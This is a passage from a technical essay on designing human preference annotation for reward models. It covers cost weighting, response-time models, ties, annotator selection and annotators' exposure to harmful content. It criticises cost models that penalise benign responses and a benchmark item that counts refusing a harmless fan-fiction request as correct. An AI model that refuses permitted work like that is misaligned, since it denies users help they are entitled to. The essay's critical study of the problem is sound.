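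A separate safety score can also be wrong. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that rewording two responses without changing their meaning can reverse a reward model's preference, including in pairs that test harmlessness.

### Who draws the region

Someone has to decide which errors count as dangerous and how much weight to give them. In the exoskeleton study, each user marked the boundary, but the researchers chose how cautiously to treat it. Kazantzidis and colleagues set the weights themselves and hope that standard values will emerge for common tasks. Dai and colleagues used 14 predefined categories, and OpenAI scores safety against its own content policy. People who might be harmed by a language model's answers have no direct say in most of these choices.

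If the region is too wide, the model learns to treat harmless responses as dangerous. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF's cost model for heavily penalising certain terms regardless of context. One of its test prompts is from a writer whose book includes a jailbreak scene. The paper also objects that the pairwise loss forces the cost model to assign a higher cost to one of two responses even when both are benign. This second objection is less serious because the safety labels should keep both costs below zero.

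Safety benchmarks can contain the same mistake. In RewardBench 2, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reviewed items that looked mislabelled and flagged six in the safety subset, fewer than in any of the other four subsets. One prompt is a request for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The benchmark counts a refusal on copyright grounds as correct and a short outline of fan fiction as wrong. Writing fan fiction isn't a safety concern, but a reward model that prefers the outline would lose a point for safety.

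A region that is too narrow leaves some harms almost unmeasured. Suppose the assistant also overlooks a drug interaction in 1 of 10,000 responses, but the developer thinks only of overdoses and raises their weight to 0.01. Of 1,000 labels, overdoses now get 164 and missed interactions get 16, down from 19. The standard error of the penalty for missed interactions rises from 0.46 to 0.49, while the criterion shows an improvement for overdoses.

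## The cost of queries to annotators

One comparison may take an annotator ten seconds and another five minutes. Difficult queries also tire annotators, making their later answers less reliable, and some responses are upsetting to read. Designs that minimise the number of labels ignore these differences and treat every label as equally demanding.

### Information per minute

To compare queries by the minute, one needs a model of how long people take to choose. The usual one is the drift-diffusion model from psychology, and *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applies it to preference queries. Evidence for A over B builds up at an average rate v, mixed with random noise. The person chooses A when the total reaches a barrier at a, and B when it reaches −a. The chance of choosing A is

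1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward gap of Δ = 2av. The average decision time is

(a / v) · tanh(av)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. For two equally good responses the average time is a², the longest possible. If a tie takes 60 seconds to decide, a gap of 2.4 takes 42 seconds and a gap of 4.6 takes 26.

Annotators also spend time reading each query. Suppose they read 240 words a minute, and the developer wants to estimate the weight of a single feature. If the weight is 1, the information per label is Δ²p(1 − p).

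| Length of the pair | Reward gap | Seconds to read and decide | Information per label | Information per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words | 2.4 | 292 | 0.44 | 5.4 |
| 200 words | 1.5 | 101 | 0.34 | 12.0 |
| 200 words | 3.0 | 86 | 0.41 | 17.0 |

The long pair provides the most information per label but the least per hour. Accounting for decision time also makes the best gap slightly wider. If reading took no time, a gap of about 3.0 would give the most information per minute, whereas a gap of 2.4 gives the most per label.

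*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* used three datasets of human choices to simulate people who had a limited amount of time rather than a limited number of queries. Of two designs that learned only from the choices, the one that concentrated on weak preferences found the best option less often than the one that ignored predicted preference strength. According to the paper, this is because weak preferences take longer to express and a developer can't reliably tell in advance which ones are weak.

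### Questions that nobody can answer

Some selection rules give their highest scores to useless questions. Volume removal, a popular rule in robotics, starts with many possible reward functions and picks the query that should rule out the most. For two options, its score is

2p̄(1 − p̄)

where p̄ is the chance that a person picks the first option, averaged over the possible reward functions. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that two identical options achieve the maximum score, because every reward function gives each of them a 50% chance. For pairs, the rule ranks candidates in the same order as the entropy of p̄ does, so it shares the weakness of the entropy rule.

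One example is a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally plausible. Under volume removal, the robot would ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would eliminate half of the possible speeds, but nobody can see the difference between the two options. Volume removal often works in practice only because the search for the best query tends to stop at a less extreme one. Information gain avoids the problem because it gives identical options a score of zero, the lowest possible.

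Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people in two simulations, one of driving and one of tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 people and a real Fetch robot. In each test, participants answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tests. In the two simulations, they also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart with the information-gain questions, and preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them.

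The user study did not test random questions. In the paper's computer simulations, information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal but only slightly fewer than random selection. Much of the benefit in the user study may therefore have come from avoiding volume removal, which is a bad rule for choosing questions.

Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a cost from each query's information gain. The cost might be the time needed to answer or the number of similar questions the person has already seen. They prove that the developer should stop when no remaining query has a gain above its cost. Answers about the same reward give overlapping information, so a later query is not expected to be worth more than the best one available now.

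For rare failures, this rule can stop too early, because a pair that would expose a confident mistake may have almost no estimated gain.

### Measurements of time and effort

Advocates of comparisons often argue that comparing is quicker and easier than rating. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026) measured 10.7 seconds per comparison of two paintings and 27.3 seconds per rated painting. Seven people each rated ten paintings and made ten comparisons, and the researchers kept the data of the five who varied their answers.

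However, participants rated each painting twice, once for beauty and once for how much they liked it. If the two ratings took equally long, each took about 13.6 seconds, and the time saved by using comparisons falls from 60% to about 20%. The saving also depends on how many comparisons are made. For 1,000 paintings, the researchers estimate 38 hours for five ratings of each, 15 hours for five comparisons per painting, and 30 hours for ten. They also report that the correlation between raters was 30% lower for comparisons.

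Answering many comparisons can be exhausting. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave. Participants watched videos and gave their preferences through pairwise comparisons, a questionnaire and free comments, in varying order. Covering every pair of settings would have taken 153 comparisons, but the researchers stopped each person after 30 minutes, when the average participant had completed 41. At that pace, all 153 would have taken almost two hours. The questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds and the free comments 6 minutes 16 seconds.

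On a standard workload questionnaire, participants rated free comments as less burdensome than comparisons on every scale. Free comments also scored lower than the rating questionnaire on mental and physical demand, but slightly higher on effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute this increase to one participant who was still tired from the comparisons. The study shows that exhaustive comparison is a poor choice for these users, but it did not test a design that selects a few informative pairs. Free comments also need interpretation. In this study, a language model turned them into rules for the robot, a step that could introduce errors.

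The cost of rating a long answer depends on what annotators have to check. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions, with three physicians per answer. Rating a whole answer took 239 seconds on average ($1.66 at the study's wage of $25 an hour), and rating up to six of its sentences separately took 460 seconds ($3.19). The table shows how well the physicians agreed, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The ranges reflect two ways of scoring the sentence ratings.

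| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

Sentence ratings are worth the extra work for finding a wrong dose, but not for judging whether an answer addresses the question. Physicians did not agree well under either method on whether an answer communicated the risks, perhaps because they had to notice what was missing. Bologna and colleagues also found that ratings of three sentences correlated strongly with ratings of six, so rating only three would save about half the work.

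Fatigue also makes answers less informative, which timing alone doesn't show. Suppose a tired annotator answers 20% of queries at random. Even if the developer knows this percentage, a comparison between two equally good responses provides 36% less information about the gap between their rewards. The loss is 65% at a gap of 2.4 and 93% at a gap of 4.6. When the gap is large, its size shows mainly in how rarely the worse response wins, and random answers obscure those rare wins. Pairs with one dangerous response should therefore come early in a session, while annotators are still attentive.

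### What response times can reveal

In the drift-diffusion model, a fast choice indicates a strong preference. If choosing A counts as +1 and choosing B as −1, then

average choice / average decision time = v / a

Suppose two flawed answers each lose all 20 comparisons with a sound one. Annotators take an average of 3 seconds to reject the first and 9 seconds to reject the second. The choices alone put no upper limit on either penalty, but when the response times are included, the estimated penalty for the first is three times as large as for the second. Response times could therefore help estimate the penalties for flawed answers that always lose.

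When the barrier is known, the model implies that a choice and its decision time together provide

tanh(Δ/2) / (2Δ)

units of information about the reward gap. This equals 0.25 for a tie, the same as the choice alone. At a gap of 4.6 it is 0.107, about 11 times as much as the choice alone provides. The formula is also proportional to the average decision time, so every pair provides the same information about its own gap per minute of deliberation, and near-ties lose their special advantage.

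In simulations from *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, adding response times reduced mistakes on all three datasets. But the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, which real annotators may not. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) presents a method that also works with other models of how people decide, and notes that many experiments already record the time stamps the method needs.

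Response times could also help when annotators disagree. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A by a gap of 1, and the other 30% prefer B by a gap of 4. The average gap favours B by 0.5, yet A wins 52% of the comparisons. The people who prefer B decide about twice as fast, which shows that they care more. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that weighting answers by response time recovers the average preference given unlimited data, even if each anonymous annotator answers only one query. The proof assumes that everyone has the same barrier.

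They tested this on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the estimated preferences had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the average of the participants' individual preferences, where 1 is a perfect match. Ignoring the times already gave about 0.994, so there was little room for improvement.

A test on language-model responses was less encouraging. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 crowdworkers. Their method ranks comparisons by apparent strength of preference and trains the model to predict larger reward gaps for the stronger ones. Ranking by response time worked poorly, even within a single annotator's answers. The researchers suspect that the recorded times were too long because annotators also had to rate separate qualities and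 justify their choices.

Agreement between annotators was a better signal. Using it raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 percentage points over an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, and Kaufmann and colleagues needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary fit. But measuring agreement required four people to judge every pair. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

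Fast answers can also be careless. In the drift-diffusion model, an annotator who halves the barrier decides a tie in a quarter of the time. On a pair with an original gap of 2.4, halving the barrier lowers the chance of picking the better response from 92% to 77%. A developer who pays per label rewards this behaviour, and might then mistake fast answers for confident ones.

### Rankings, ties and "can't tell"

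An annotator can rank five responses instead of choosing between two. The ranking implies the results of ten pairwise comparisons, but these are not independent, since misreading one response affects four of them. If the responses are equally good and the annotator ranks them by repeatedly picking the best remaining one, the ranking provides as much information as 5.4 separate comparisons, which would require reading about eleven responses. Naming only the best of the five is quicker, but provides as much information as 1.6 comparisons.

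Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, collected partial rankings from 432 crowdworkers, who judged the populations of countries, the earnings of films and the prices of paintings. In trials with sets of four to six items, larger sets generally gave a more accurate overall ranking but were more demanding for the workers, so the researchers used sets of five.

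Some participants also predicted how others would answer. The method favours answers that are more popular than people predicted, which can identify the truth even when most people are wrong. It recovered the correct rankings better than ordinary voting rules. This could help when only a few annotators recognise a dangerous dose and know that most people will miss it. However, the questions in the experiment were about facts, and each prediction is an extra task.

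A forced choice produces a label even when the annotator has no preference. Bıyık and colleagues add an "about equal" option, with

P(A) = σ(Δ − δ) and P(B) = σ(−Δ − δ)

where δ is the smallest difference that people can notice, and "about equal" takes up the remaining probability. If δ is 1, people choose "about equal" 46% of the time for a tie and 17% of the time for a gap of 2.4. At that gap, an answer provides 0.16 units of information, compared with 0.076 for a forced choice. The extra option makes an answer of "A" or "B" more meaningful, and it also reduced wrong answers in their simulations. A developer who discards ties loses part of this benefit.

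Graded answers can also show which labels to trust. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose among "much better", "slightly better" and "about the same". Ten of them repeated some of their judgements three days later and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were less consistent, so the researchers tested models only on clear preferences. That makes sense for a benchmark, but annotators who barely notice a wrong dose might also report only a slight preference.

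"About equal" also differs from "I can't judge". An annotator who doesn't know the correct dose may find two medical answers equally good, and recording this as a tie would lower the estimated penalty for an overdose. A separate "can't judge" option would let the developer send the pair to someone with the right knowledge. Ghafouri and colleagues argue more generally that researchers should check whether annotators' responses reflect real preferences before combining them.

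### Choosing the annotator

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, select the pair and the annotator together. They assume that an annotator prefers A to B with probability p = σ(βΔ), where Δ is the reward gap between A and B, and β measures the annotator's reliability on that type of question. A doctor might have a high β for medicine and a low one for law. Each answer provides β²p(1 − p) of information about the reward gap, and the method picks the pair and annotator that most increase the determinant of the information matrix. They prove that, as the number of labels grows, this gives a more precise reward estimate than selecting only pairs or only annotators.

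The most reliable annotator is not always the most informative under this model.

| Reward gap | Information from a reliable annotator (β = 2) | Information from an unreliable annotator (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.059 |
| 4.6 | 0.0004 | 0.021 |

At a gap of 1, the reliable annotator provides seven times as much information as the unreliable one, and would be worth up to seven times the pay. At a gap of 4.6, the unreliable annotator provides about 50 times as much as the reliable one, who almost always chooses the better response and so reveals little about the size of the gap. For a given gap Δ, information is highest when the annotator's reliability β makes βΔ about 2.4.

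Applied literally, the formula would assign the clearest cases of danger to the least reliable annotators. This would be a mistake whenever those annotators are unreliable because they don't recognise the danger. Experts should judge these pairs, and adding intermediate responses would help measure the penalty.

Liu and colleagues treat β as known in their main theory and suggest estimating it from earlier labels. A rare failure may have few earlier labels.

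### Exposure to harmful content

A graphic description of abuse can distress annotators even if they judge it correctly, whereas dangerous text such as a wrong dose can be easy to read. In a 2023 investigation for *TIME*, Billy Perrigo interviewed four workers in Kenya who had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI through the contractor Sama. All four said the work had left them mentally scarred, and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American content moderators who said their work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. These cases show that the harm can be serious, but not how common it is or how it grows with exposure.

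Searching for rare failures makes annotators see harmful responses much more often. Suppose an annotator judges 200 pairs a day. If the pairs are drawn at random from a policy that fails once in 10,000 responses, the annotator sees a pair with one harmful response about once every 25 working days. If the developer instead pairs ordinary responses with altered ones that fail 20% of the time, the annotator sees about 40 such pairs a day. Collecting 100 of these pairs exposes annotators to about 100 harmful responses under either design, but the second concentrates them in a few days of work.

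Better designs can reduce annotators' total exposure to harmful responses. In the earlier example of a penalty of 4.6, using an intermediate response replaced about 2,100 direct comparisons with 1,000 indirect ones. Only 500 of these included the harmful response, so exposure fell by about three-quarters. Developers can also leave out pairs in which both responses have the same failure, since these expose the annotator to two harmful responses without providing information about the penalty.

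AI judges can take over most of the reading, but people still have to check their labels. If experts check 300 random labels and find no mistakes, the developer can be 95% confident that the judge's error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without a mistake. A judge that does well on ordinary pairs may still do badly on harmful ones, so the checks have to include many of the responses that the judge was meant to spare people from reading.

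Automatic filters have a similar limitation. They can remove disturbing material that a project doesn't need to learn about, but someone has to label examples to train them. The Kenyan workers were labeling such examples for OpenAI, to train a system that detects toxic text.

Rotation spreads harmful material over more people. If ten annotators share 400 harmful responses equally, each reads 40. This helps if harm builds up with repeated exposure, but it may not if a single passage can cause lasting distress. Rotation also conflicts with choosing the best annotator for each query, which could send every harmful medical answer to the same two or three doctors. Adding an exposure penalty to the selection score would not fully protect them, because an informative enough pair can outweigh any fixed penalty. A firm daily limit for each person, with the right to skip any query, would protect them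 more reliably.
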